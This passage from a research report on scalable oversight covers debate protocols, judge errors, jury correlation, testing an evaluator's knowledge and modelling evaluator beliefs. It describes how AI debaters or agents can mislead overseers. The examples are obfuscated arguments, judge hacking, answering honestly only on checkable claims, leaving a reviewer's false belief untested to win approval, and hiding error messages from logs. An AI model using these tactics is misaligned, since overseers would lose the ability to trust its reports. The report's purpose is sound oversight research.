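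With fewer rounds, a debate can leave the judge confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the patch for the shop's ordering software is unsafe only if sort() rearranges the original array and another script reads that array later. Both are true. The programmer judging the debate gives the first a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.2, and she treats them as independent, so she starts out 98% sure that the patch is safe. If each debater may reveal two facts, the critic reveals both of these and her estimate drops to zero. If each may reveal only one, the critic does best to reveal what sort() does. The defender then reveals something true but irrelevant, such as the colour of the panel, and she ends up 80% sure that the patch is safe.

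Both debaters can foresee this, and each wants to be close to the judge's final estimate, so both will answer "80% safe" from the start, although the correct figure is zero. The defender stalls by remarking on the colour, and Kovařík and Carey designed their model to capture the incentive to do this.

If the programmer already knew what sort() does, she would start 80% sure that the patch is safe, and the one fact about the other script would lower that to zero. The number of rounds a debate needs therefore depends on how many relevant facts the judge lacks. Even a few missing facts can matter a lot. If the answer depends on whether an even number of ten switches are on, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be on or off, she will still be only 50% sure of the answer after seeing nine of them.

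Kovařík and Carey's model allows the judge to be ignorant but not systematically wrong. The world is drawn from the same distribution that she uses as her prior, so she is calibrated, and she updates without error. The model therefore can't represent a programmer who is wrongly certain that sort() makes a copy, because she gives the actual world a probability of zero.

### The judge as an oracle

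Later theoretical work separates the judge from the procedure that uses her answers. In the notation of Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, M is a long computation that would give a safe answer if anyone could afford to run it in full. At various points, usually at the ends of its branches, M puts a question to a human oracle H. Formally,

H: X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. The output is a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on different days.

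For the patch, M could be a review in which the programmer answers, for each of 500 scripts, whether it reads the array after the panel has run, and her answers are then combined. In a debate, Alice claims that no script does, Bob names one that does, and the programmer answers a single question about it. Debate is thus a way to find out what M would have concluded while asking the programmer fewer questions. It can't correct M's conclusion if the programmer's answers would have misled the full review too.

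H has no memory from one question to the next. If the programmer can't answer a question without knowing that sort() rearranges its input, the question has to include that fact. The debater who writes the question therefore has to judge what the programmer already knows, although the notation has no symbol for that knowledge.

In the 2018 version, an honest debater might have to work through an exponentially large computation to play well. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and two co-authors proposed doubly-efficient debate, which keeps the judge's work manageable and lets the honest debater win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The method also covers oracles that answer with some randomness.

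A dishonest debater can also win by splitting a false claim into so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one in a reasonable time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that this kind of obfuscation appeared in OpenAI's 2020 studies with human debaters, where dishonest debaters could also win by using ambiguous language.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs to deal with this problem:

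1. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each smaller claim.
3. The prover picks one of them and argues that its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach a question that the human can answer.

The estimator doesn't have to find the faulty step. If one step in a hundred is wrong and neither debater can tell which, the estimator can give each step a 0.99 probability of being correct. The prover then can't expect to prove the estimate wrong on any particular step.

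The guarantee for an honest prover depends on a stability condition: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the probability of the conclusion much. A chain of 100 independent steps fails this condition. If each step is certain, the conclusion is certain, but if each has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion's probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on every step of a long chain.

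All these protocols need an oracle whose answers are good enough for M. Random errors are fairly easy to handle. If the programmer is wrong 10% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if she believes that sort() makes a copy, asking again doesn't help, because she will give the same wrong answer each time. M would have to get the fact another way, for example by asking her to sort three numbers and say what the original list now contains. Irving thinks this demands a lot of M, because its designer usually doesn't know where the errors are.

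Correct answers to the small questions may not be enough either. Suppose two tests each have a 10% chance of missing a fault in the patch. They both miss it 1% of the time if they are independent, but may both miss it 10% of the time if they use the same sample data. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that debate does not yet have a good way to combine correlated evidence like this. They also describe tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a safety test on one model implies about another. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among the things that debate needs in order to reward the right behaviour.

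Human input may be less useful in future debates than it was in earlier experiments. *Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports a reanalysis of studies that seemed to show the value of simple oversight protocols. According to the paper, the evaluators knew things the models didn't, which probably contributed to those results, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Arguments that survive a share of errors

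Irving proposes replacing the assumption of a reliable oracle with the weaker assumption that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also replace the judge's answers with any he likes, on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the total. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every such replacement.

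In the example with the primes, suppose each number from 1 to 128 counts equally and ε is 0.03, so Bob can replace three of the judge's answers. If the judge thinks 91 is prime, Bob replaces that answer, and Alice can no longer win with her claim of 32 primes. But Bob can also defeat the true claim of exactly 31, by declaring that 97 is not prime. A claim of more than 25 primes survives, because three replacements can't bring the count down that far. The protocol protects the judge from arguments that rely on a few of her errors, but it also rejects true conclusions that depend on a few of her correct answers. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have limited computing power.

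The rule is incomplete until it specifies which questions are used to measure the fraction. They could be the questions that people normally receive, or the questions on which debates end once the debaters have learned to play well. The two fractions can be very different. A judge might be wrong about only 1 in 100 ordinary arithmetic questions, but if trained debaters steer 60 out of 100 debates to numbers such as 91, she may be wrong in most of them. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar concentration of mistakes in AI-written research, because training for human approval leaves the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

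Measuring ε over ordinary questions also gives Bob too much power if debates end on unusual ones. Suppose the questions that debates end on make up less than 1% of ordinary questions. If ε is 0.01, Bob could replace the answers to all of them, and Alice could never establish anything.

Developers may not know the distribution of ordinary questions, but they can learn which questions debates reach by watching trained debaters. However, watching the debaters doesn't show whether the judge answered correctly. For either distribution, developers still have to assume a limit on her errors.

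### Cross-examining a frozen copy

Bob also needs a practical way to choose his set, which could contain far more questions than he could list. Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, as a classifier:

1. The debaters receive the question, and the developers save a copy of Bob's state at that moment.
2. To find out whether a question belongs to Bob's set, they ask Cliff whether he would reject the judge's answer to it.
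3. They reset Cliff to the saved state after each reply, so that he can't adapt his replies to earlier questions.
4. They draw sample questions from the chosen distribution and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
5. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

The check in step 4 takes little work. If ε is 0.01 and the sample has 1,000 questions, Cliff should reject about ten at most. If he rejects fifty, he has broken the rule. Both debaters can also predict what Cliff will say, because they know everything he knew when the developers made the copy.

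This is difficult because Cliff has to work out a lot before the debate begins. In the debate about primes, he would have to realise in advance that the judge might be wrong about 91. Irving considers building up Cliff's choices during the debate instead, but different branches of an argument may depend on the same question, and Irving doesn't know how they should share Bob's limited allowance.

### Can anyone verify ε?

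In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment. Many of the questions that developers want people to answer have no known correct answers to compare against.

A reply suggests giving some questions to teams with more expertise and time. If their answers are more accurate, and the developers know which distribution to sample from, the difference gives some information about ε. This would catch the programmer's mistake about sort(), which any JavaScript specialist could correct, but not a mistake that the specialists share.

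The discussion also contains a more pragmatic answer, which is to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. This shows how many errors the protocol can tolerate, but not how many the judge makes. If progress stops at an ε of 2% and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply.

Wei Dai used an analogy to raise another problem. In it, an oracle knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program will. Here ε is a share of all possible programs. The oracle's answers that bear on this program are a tiny part of the total, so Bob can replace all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove her case without the oracle.

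The same could happen with the patch. Questions about sort() are surely well under 1% of all the questions programmers face. If ε is 1% of those, Bob can replace everything the programmer says about sort(), including what she reports seeing when she reads the documentation or runs a test. Measuring ε over questions about this patch alone would limit Bob more, but then even one mistake by the programmer might exceed the limit.

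### Several judges

Another way to protect a debate from one person's errors is to use a jury. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that the original version assumes voters are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, vote independently, and choose between two options. Under these conditions, if each judge is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 87% with seven.

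By the same calculation, if each judge is right only 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 22% of the time and a majority of seven only 13%. Even though most people are right about most numbers, a larger jury makes Alice more likely to win if she can steer the dispute to a number that most people get wrong.

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss the danger of judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval through her errors instead of through correct answers. As Carro and colleagues describe the paper, it raises four open questions about juries: how well jurors' confidence matches their accuracy, how diverse they should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether people and AI systems should serve together. It predicts that adding jurors won't help if they share a bias. It also argues that a jury must be reliable on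 the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, not just on average ones. Carro and colleagues found gains from voting among human judges, but their debaters argued for assigned statements and could not search for claims that the jurors would judge poorly.

Even when judges are right more often than not, correlated errors limit what a jury can add. For a panel of n judges who each have an error rate e, with an average correlation r between their errors, *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the panel's error as proportional to

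e(1 − e)[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

If r is 0, seven judges reduce the variance to a seventh of a single judge's. If r is 0.5, they reduce it only to four sevenths, as 1.75 independent judges would, and a panel of any size does no better than two independent judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 are typical for AI judges trained on overlapping data, which puts the limit between about 1.4 and 3.3 independent judges. These figures don't apply directly to people, but programmers who learned JavaScript from the same tutorials may share mistakes too.

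Combining the judges' verdicts differently doesn't solve this. *RoPoLL* explains that when most of the judges are unreliable, they can make any answer look right, so no method can recover the truth without further information about how they fail.

### When debaters know different things

A debate's value may also depend on how much the debaters' knowledge differs. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for this. Young represents each possible answer as a point in a space with many dimensions. The answers that a model can express lie in a flat region of this space, and the scoring rule favours one direction. K is the best score that the stronger model can reach alone. The quantity η measures how much the other model adds in directions that the stronger one lacks. Since the two contributions are at right angles, Pythagoras's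 theorem gives √(K² + η²) as the best combined score. The advantage of debate is therefore

Δ = √(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.6 and η is 0.1, Δ is about 0.008, which would hardly justify the cost of running a second model. If η is also 0.6, Δ is about 0.25, so a sixfold increase in private knowledge makes debate's advantage about thirty times as large. If the two models are identical, η is zero and so is the advantage. This counts against using two copies of one model as debaters, a convenient option that Irving and colleagues had seen as a way to give both sides equal ability.

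Competition can also prevent debaters from combining what they know. In one of Young's examples, the best answer requires a contribution from each model, but each receives a bonus for arguing only its own side. Both models argue only their own side if the bonus is larger than what they would gain by combining their contributions. If the best combined score is 0.85 and the score from arguing separately is 0.6, this happens once the bonus exceeds 0.25.

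The formula compares debaters with each other and leaves out the judge's knowledge, because Young assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly. If two copies of the same model held the debate about Bali, both would know all about passports, but each would still raise points that the judge had forgotten. The formula gives this debate a value of zero, since a perfect judge would have scored the answers correctly without it. Alice and Bob both know that 91 is 7 × 13, but the outcome of their debate depends on whether the judge does. Young acknowledges that real judges are imperfect and might fail to recognise a better answer known to only one debater, and that a fuller analysis would include the judge's quality as a separate variable.

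## Can each party assume and test the other's knowledge instead of agreeing on premises?

In the debate about primes, Bob could ask the judge whether 91 is prime before he decides how much to explain. An assume-and-test procedure does the same for a whole argument. The party who relies on the argument takes six steps:

1. List the premises that the argument needs.
2. Estimate how likely the other party is to know each one.
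3. Presume the premises she probably knows.
4. Test the ones that could change her verdict.
5. Explain a premise if she fails its test.
6. Test her again with a different question.

Nobody appears to have published this sequence as a replacement for agreeing on premises, but most of its parts exist separately. Philosophers of language have described how speakers presume premises, and psychologists have described how speakers confirm and repair understanding. Designers of tutoring software have a method for estimating knowledge from answers. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a full protocol, but in theirs the human tests the AI system, and her knowledge stays fixed during the review. Choosing tests by their effect on the verdict, the cost rule below, and the combination of all six steps are this report's synthesis, and no experiment seems to have tried them together.

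### Presuming a premise

Suppose the agent's summary reads, "Because sort() rearranges the array, the panel runs after dispatch." The sentence presupposes that sort() rearranges the array, without arguing for it. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, pointed out that listeners usually begin to take for granted what such a sentence presupposes, which he called accommodation. If someone says that all Fred's children are asleep and nobody objects, the others will assume from then on that Fred has children.

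An agent can often presume a premise without first getting agreement, because a listener who didn't know it can accept it and carry on, which linguists call accommodation. Suppose the agent presumes that sort() changes a list in place. A programmer who knows this reads on, and one who thinks sort() makes a copy can object, which shows the agent what to explain. In *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), Clark and Schaefer observe that people in a conversation presuppose different things, though usually not drastically different ones, so most presumptions should do no harm. But if the programmer says nothing, the agent can't tell whether she already knew the premise, learned it from the sentence or skimmed past it.

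People can accept a false premise in the same way. Loftus (1975), in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, showed 150 students a video of a car accident. She asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, and the other half how fast it was going along the country road. The video showed no barn, but a week later 17.3% of the first group said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of the second.

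Another of her experiments compared questions that presupposed an object with questions that merely asked about it, using five things that were not in the film. One group heard questions that took them for granted ("Did you see the children getting on the school bus?"), another heard direct questions ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"), and a third heard neither. A week later, the first group wrongly reported seeing these things 29.2% of the time, the second 15.6% and the third 8.4%. Presupposing an object increased false reports much more than asking about it did, although direct questions may increase them too.

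People are more careful when they know the speaker has a stake in the matter. Dodd and Bradshaw (1980), in *Leading Questions and Memory: Pragmatic Constraints*, repeated the experiment with slides of a staged accident and four false details. Students who read leading questions with no stated source later reported an average of 0.94 false details out of four, compared with 0.43 for students who read neutral questions. When the instructions attributed the leading questions to a lawyer for the driver who caused the accident, the average was 0.54, not significantly different from the neutral group's.

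A judge in a debate is like the students who knew about the lawyer, because she knows that both debaters want to win. A programmer who has worked with her coding agent for months probably treats it more like a neutral bystander, so she may accept what it presupposes more readily. The percentages don't apply to her, because the students had to rely on memory and she can look at the code. But the experiments do suggest that a test question should presuppose little. If the agent asks her "How does your dispatch code cope with the reordered array?", it gives the answer away, and if it were wrong about sort(), it would pass its mistake on to her. "What order will the array be in after the panel has run?" presupposes much less.

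### Confirming that she has understood

Speakers usually look for signs of understanding as well as objections, as Clark and Brennan explain in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that she understands. They continue until both believe she has understood well enough for their current purpose, a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. How much evidence people want depends on what is at stake. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back over 70% of the time, which few people would do with a number mentioned in casual conversation.

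A listener can give some evidence that she understands by continuing to pay attention or saying "uh-huh", but she gives much stronger evidence by doing whatever should come next, such as answering a question. In a Marx Brothers exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he replies that he is ticklish. If he had only nodded, she would not have discovered the misunderstanding.

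If the programmer replies "okay" to the agent's summary, the agent learns little about whether she understood it. "Sorts in place, got it" is only a little better, since she could repeat the words and still think sort() creates a second list. But if she replies, "Then I'll move the invoice script to the morning," she has shown that she knows what sort() does and has worked out a consequence. The agent can often get this evidence without quizzing her, by asking for a decision the work already requires, such as which scripts have to finish before the panel runs.

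Her reply also avoids the endless confirmations in the game with Lizzi and Joanna. The other person might have to confirm an "uh-huh", but a reply that moves the work forward shows understanding without calling for a separate confirmation.

Checking whether someone has understood takes more effort in some media than in others. People talking face to face can see a puzzled look and respond at once. People using email can't, although the reader can reread a message and the writer can revise it before sending. Code review is similar to email. Each question interrupts the programmer, and the agent can't see her frown, so it should save its questions for points where she has to respond anyway.

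Clark and Brennan also argue that people try to minimise the total effort of both parties. Offering an imperfect version and letting the listener correct it can be easier than finding the perfect wording alone. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how pairs repair, expand or replace a description until both accept it. The last two steps of the assume-and-test procedure apply the same cycle to premises. But the two parties may want different amounts of evidence of understanding. A father teaching his five-year-old son a game may keep testing him long after the boy thinks he understands, and a programmer may lose patience with an agent that does the same.

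### Estimating what she knows

The agent needs a starting estimate of what the programmer knows before it asks her anything. In *Common Ground*, Clark (2025) distinguishes what people share because they belong to the same community from what they share because they experienced something together. Doctors can assume that other doctors know the word "infarction". A visitor who wants directions may first ask a stranger, "Are you from around here?", because the answer indicates whether the stranger knows hundreds of local facts. The agent could ask the programmer how often she writes JavaScript, and her answer would change its estimates for several premises at once. It may also know from earlier sessions that she wrote the dispatch code.

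Bayesian knowledge tracing turns her later answers into better estimates. Corbett and Anderson introduced it in 1994 to track what students know, and *StanBKT* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely studied and applied models of its kind. For each skill or fact, as *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) sets out, it uses four numbers:

- p, the probability that the person already knows it.
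- s, the slip rate, which is the probability that she gives a wrong answer although she knows it.
- g, the guess rate, which is the probability that she gives the right answer although she doesn't know it.
- t, the probability that she learns it from one round of practice.

If she gives the right answer, Bayes' rule changes p to

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g],

and if she gives a wrong answer, it changes p to

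ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)].

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the programmer knows what sort() does to its input. It assumes a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.25. If she correctly says the array will be in order of value, the estimate rises to 0.54/0.64, or about 0.84. A second right answer, to a different question about sort(), raises it to 0.95. If she gets the first question wrong, the estimate falls to 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. These figures leave out any learning between questions.

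An argument with several premises needs more evidence than these estimates suggest. If the patch's five premises are independent and each starts at 0.6, the probabilities are:

| Right answers on each premise | She knows a given premise | She knows all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

After one right answer on each of the five premises, she is still more likely than not to be missing at least one. After two right answers on each, the probability that she is missing at least one is still 0.22. This is one reason to test only the premises that could change the verdict. If only two of them could, two right answers on each give a probability of about 0.90 that she knows both.

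The standard model treats skills as independent, but someone who knows what JavaScript's sort() does is more likely to know how a comparison rule works. If the probability that she knows each premise is 0.84, the probability that she knows all five could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.84, depending on how they are related. It will be above 0.43, the value under independence, if people who know one premise tend to know the others.

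The starting estimate matters too, because an agent that initially overestimates what its evaluator knows will stop asking questions too early. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes software that imitates a learner, starts from a probability of 0.10, with a slip rate of 0.05 and a guess rate of 0.20. With those values, one right answer raises the estimate only to 0.35.

A question that tests whether the evaluator knows a premise must also be as hard as the use she will make of it. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) gives the example of a student whose knowledge is estimated at 0.64 and who fails when the difficulty of the questions rises from 0.62 to 0.72. Similarly, a programmer may know that sort() works in place but not see that the panel will therefore disrupt a script that runs in the evening.

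Knowledge tracing originally used records of right and wrong answers. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) notes that in ordinary conversation the evidence is implicit in what people say, and researchers now use language models to extract it. An agent could therefore update its estimates of what the programmer knows from her earlier messages, without questioning her. The same review argues that such an estimate should be judged by whether it changes what the tutor does next.

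Knowledge tracing has only two states, knowing and not knowing, so an estimate of 0.17 could describe a programmer who has no idea what sort() does or one who is sure that it makes a copy. But if she replies "order of arrival, because the sorted list is a new one", her answer shows the agent which false belief to correct.

### When another question is worth its cost

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. Suppose that after a right answer it will presume the premise, and after a wrong one it will explain it. The question then prevents a mistake only if the programmer doesn't know the premise and also fails to guess the answer, which has a probability of (1 − p)(1 − g). Let L be the average loss if she approves the patch without knowing the premise, k the cost of asking, and e the cost of an explanation. If the explanation works, another question is worth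 asking when

k + e × P(wrong answer) < (1 − p)(1 − g)L.

Say that a question takes one minute of her time and an explanation three. With the same starting estimate and error rates as before, the agent should continue only when the loss is above these thresholds:

| Right answers so far | Ask again if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 minutes |
| 1 | 14 minutes |
| 2 | 38 minutes |
| 3 | 126 minutes |

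If the programmer would see at once that the panel looks wrong with fewer than ten orders, and could fix it in five minutes, the agent shouldn't ask about that premise. If her ignorance about sort() would waste an hour on average, it should ask up to three questions. Under this rule, the agent looks only one question ahead, so it may sometimes stop asking too soon.

The agent could also explain the premise without asking questions first. When the possible loss is 60 minutes, presuming that she knows about sort() loses 24 minutes on average. Asking up to three questions reduces this to about 4.2 minutes, including her time and the remaining risk. An explanation would take only three minutes if she were certain to take it in. But if she reads just two in five unrequested explanations with care, explaining at once loses 17.4 minutes on average. Testing is therefore worthwhile when it gives her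 a reason to read an explanation that she would otherwise skim. When one short sentence is enough and she is almost certain to notice it, the agent should just write the sentence.

This calculation assumes that explanations work, and some evidence suggests that AI systems don't reliably adapt them to the listener. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had 277 participants learn about a board game, black holes or sleep from a language model. In one condition, the model was instructed to check what participants understood and adjust its explanations. It asked more checking questions, and participants rated it as more responsive. But they answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% for participants whose model didn't have these instructions.

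More people did very well with the instructed model and more did badly, which the average does not show. Participants said they didn't understand in only 14 conversations. After they did, the model's explanations became easier to read for two of the topics but harder for the board game. The model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which is far behind current systems, so a newer model might adapt better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that asking a checking question helps in itself.

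The second test therefore matters. Suppose the programmer gets the question about sort() wrong, which lowers the estimate to 0.17, and a good explanation has a 0.7 chance of teaching her the premise. After the explanation, the estimate rises to 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.7, or about 0.75. If she then answers a new question correctly, it rises to 0.92. The new question should ask her to apply the premise, because she could repeat the explanation's wording without understanding it.

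### Testing the AI system

The evaluator can test the AI system too, as judges in consultancy already do, but the answers may not help much if she can't check them. One prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tells debaters to answer the judge's questions in whatever way most supports their argument. It also gives them no information about the judge, so they have no stated basis for deciding what she needs explained.

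Zhang and colleagues count an answer as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing the check, whatever the AI system replies. Questions that merely ask for clarification may guide the next check, but they don't count. Each check has a bound q on the probability that a false claim passes when the human does everything correctly. If she carries out the check correctly with probability at least c, the bound becomes

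q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence for the claim starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. She accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. She rejects it as soon as a check fails or she runs out of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the bounds are right, the probability that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, however the AI system adapts its answers.

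For the patch, the programmer could test the agent's claim that no other script reads the array after the panel has run. Suppose five scripts use the array. She lists them herself, picks one at random, asks the agent to show when that script reads the array, and compares the reply with the file. If one script reads the array too late, she has a 1/5 chance of picking it, so q is 0.8. If she checks correctly 95% of the time, q̄ is 0.81. For δ = 0.05 she needs 15 passes.

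That is a poor use of her time, and every extra check is another chance to reject a sound patch. Even if the agent always answers well, the guaranteed probability that a true claim survives 15 checks is only 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. She would do better to read each of the five scripts once, which catches a late one with probability 0.95 and lets a true claim through with probability at least 0.77.

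Other claims are much easier to test. To check what sort() does to its input, she can ask the agent for a three-line program that sorts some numbers and prints the original list, then read and run it. A false claim can't pass if she does this correctly, so q is 0 and q̄ is 0.05, and a single pass is enough for δ = 0.05. Questions are therefore most useful where a wrong claim would probably fail the first check.

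These guarantees are mathematical, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the protocol with people. In their simulations, a second language model played the human. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

The evaluator can also test how well the AI system predicts what she knows. Before she answers the questions about the five premises, the system records the probability that she will answer each one correctly, and she sees these predictions only after answering. Suppose it predicts 0.9 for every question, and she gets three of the five right. The average squared error of its predictions is (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²)/5 = 0.33. Predicting 0.5 every time, which is equivalent to guessing, would have given a lower error of 0.25. Five questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the record can grow over many reviews.

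The most informative predictions are of her mistakes, since any agent can predict that an experienced programmer will be right about arrays. If the agent predicts that she will say "order of arrival" because she thinks sort() makes a copy, and she gives that answer, it has a good model of that belief. The record would also show that the agent had identified her mistake before she gave her verdict. If the summary it had written for her left out what sort() does, she could ask why.

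### Where tests can replace agreement

Agreement on a premise usually depends on an answer too, and that answer is often weak evidence of understanding. If the agent asks the programmer whether she accepts that the patch sorts the array, nearly everyone in her position will say yes, including people who think it sorts a copy. If 98% of those who understand the premise say yes and 90% of the others do too, a "yes" raises the probability that she understands it from 0.60 to only 0.62. A right answer to the question about the array's order raises it to 0.84. Seeking agreement on all five premises takes longer than asking that question and may give the agent less information.

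Tests can replace prior agreement when the judge needs only her own knowledge of particular premises to reach a verdict. If the programmer knows what sort() does, she can judge the patch equally well whether or not she and the agent discussed the function first. The agent only has to be confident enough, given the stakes, that she knows it, as with common p-belief, so neither party needs full common knowledge. When the agent asks her openly and she answers, both can also see what she knows and what the agent will now rely on. In this sense, testing produces agreement, but only on the premises that seemed doubtful.

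Assuming and testing the other's knowledge doesn't work for the rules of the procedure. Suppose the programmer clicks "approve" to mean that the patch may go on a test site, while the agent takes it as permission to install the patch in the shop. Each finds their own reading natural, so neither thinks to test it. Even if each privately knew what the button was supposed to mean, the programmer would also need to know that the agent would act on that meaning. Likewise, the rule against switching arguments in a debate works only if both debaters expect the judge to apply it.

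Accommodation can't supply such rules either. Lewis compared conversation with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls. If he walks after three, his action doesn't change the count to four. A protocol's rules should be just as fixed, or a debater could change them by acting as if they were different. The parties should therefore agree on the rules publicly and in advance. This takes much less work than agreeing on premises, because there are few rules and they stay the same from one patch to the next. Assuming and testing each other's knowledge can't fully replace agreement, but the parties can limit what they agree on to the rules and the meaning of the verdict.

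A programmer can also fake her answers by pasting the agent's question into another AI system and returning its reply. If people who don't know the premise answer correctly 90% of the time this way, and so do people who know it, a right answer leaves the estimate unchanged at 0.6. Looking something up is fine if she learns it, so the agent needs questions that distinguish learning from copying, such as which of her own scripts the change would affect. Where the stakes justify it, an auditor could test her without AI assistance, as Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI research.

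An AI system can also fake competence. If it can tell which claims the programmer can check, it can answer those honestly and mislead her about the rest. Choosing scripts at random helps because the agent doesn't know in advance which one she will pick. Using a frozen copy, as Irving suggests, also helps because the copy can't adapt to her earlier questions. Neither method helps with claims she can't check, and agreeing on those claims beforehand wouldn't make them any safer.

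Tests can also miss a premise that nobody listed. For example, the courier's own software might read the array overnight, which neither the agent nor the programmer has considered. Asking AI systems to find every hidden premise doesn't yet solve this. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reviews research showing that models have trouble identifying and refuting false presuppositions in questions, even after training for the task.

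Challenging every premise also produces false alarms. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that systems which check every presupposition in a question give worse answers to ordinary questions, because a weak fact-checker rejects true presuppositions that it can't prove. Suppose 5 premises in 100 are false, and a checker catches all of them but also rejects a tenth of the true ones. It raises 14 or 15 alarms, about two thirds of them false, and the programmer soon learns to ignore them.

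Questions about outcomes are more likely to reveal a missing premise. The agent can ask the programmer in which order tomorrow's parcels will leave, or what would make her regret approving the patch. If she predicts the wrong order, she is missing a premise, even if it isn't on the agent's list. If she mentions the courier's software, she has supplied the premise herself. These questions can't reveal a premise that neither of them suspects, but listing shared premises at the start would miss it too.

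The party in charge of the tests may still gain from leaving a false assumption alone. If Alice wins when the judge believes 91 is prime, she won't ask about it. A coding agent rewarded for approvals has a similar reason not to test the programmer's belief about sort(). It could assume she knows what sort() does, point to the sentence in its summary that mentions sorting, and later claim that nobody objected.

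In a debate, the opponent has the opposite incentive. Bob gains if the judge learns about 91, so he should be able to ask her test questions too. A single agent reviewing its own patch with the programmer has no such opponent, so somebody other than the agent should choose at least some of the tests. This could be a second system rewarded for finding premises she doesn't know. The programmer can also keep a few questions of her own that the agent has not seen. Opening agreements need the same protection, since a party that benefits from a false premise will put it on the list.

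## How can an evaluator's beliefs be written down formally?

Knowledge tracing gives the coding agent a probability that the programmer knows each premise. These probabilities aren't enough to work out what her approval means if she was mistaken about the patch, or which mistakes the agent has to correct before she can judge it. Researchers have developed a different formalism for each task. The agent can use a human belief model to interpret feedback she has already given, and model reconciliation, which comes from research on robot planning, to choose what to explain to her.

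### Beliefs about what happened

One way to write down an evaluator's beliefs is as a set of probabilities. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) does this for evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, an agent has to install software, and the evaluator reads a log of the results. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

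Her belief is B(s | o), the probability she gives to a sequence of events s after making the observations o. If G(s) is the value she would place on the sequence if she saw all of it, her estimate after seeing o is the average

Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all sequences s.

Suppose the evaluator assigns a value of 0 to no installation attempt, −5 to a failed installation with a visible error, and −6 to one with a hidden error, because hiding the error makes it harder to fix. If she sees a silent log and thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, her expected value is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3. She therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one, although she would rate it lower if she knew about the error.

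In RLHF, evaluators usually compare two outputs. Lang and colleagues use a common assumption about such choices, which is that people tend to pick the option they value more but are less consistent when the two are close. She picks the first option with probability

1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is the difference between her two estimates and β measures how consistent she is. If β is 1, she prefers the silent log to the visible error 88% of the time. If she could see everything, she would prefer the run with the hidden error only 27% of the time. A learning algorithm that assumes she saw everything will conclude from the 88% that hiding errors is good.

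Training of this kind favours whatever looks best to the evaluator, and Lang and colleagues distinguish two resulting faults. In deceptive inflation, a system looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate it more. In overjustification, it makes her underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result. They compare overjustification to a student who spends a whole hour telling an adviser about last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, a system that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults, compared with a system that is best but doesn't look it.

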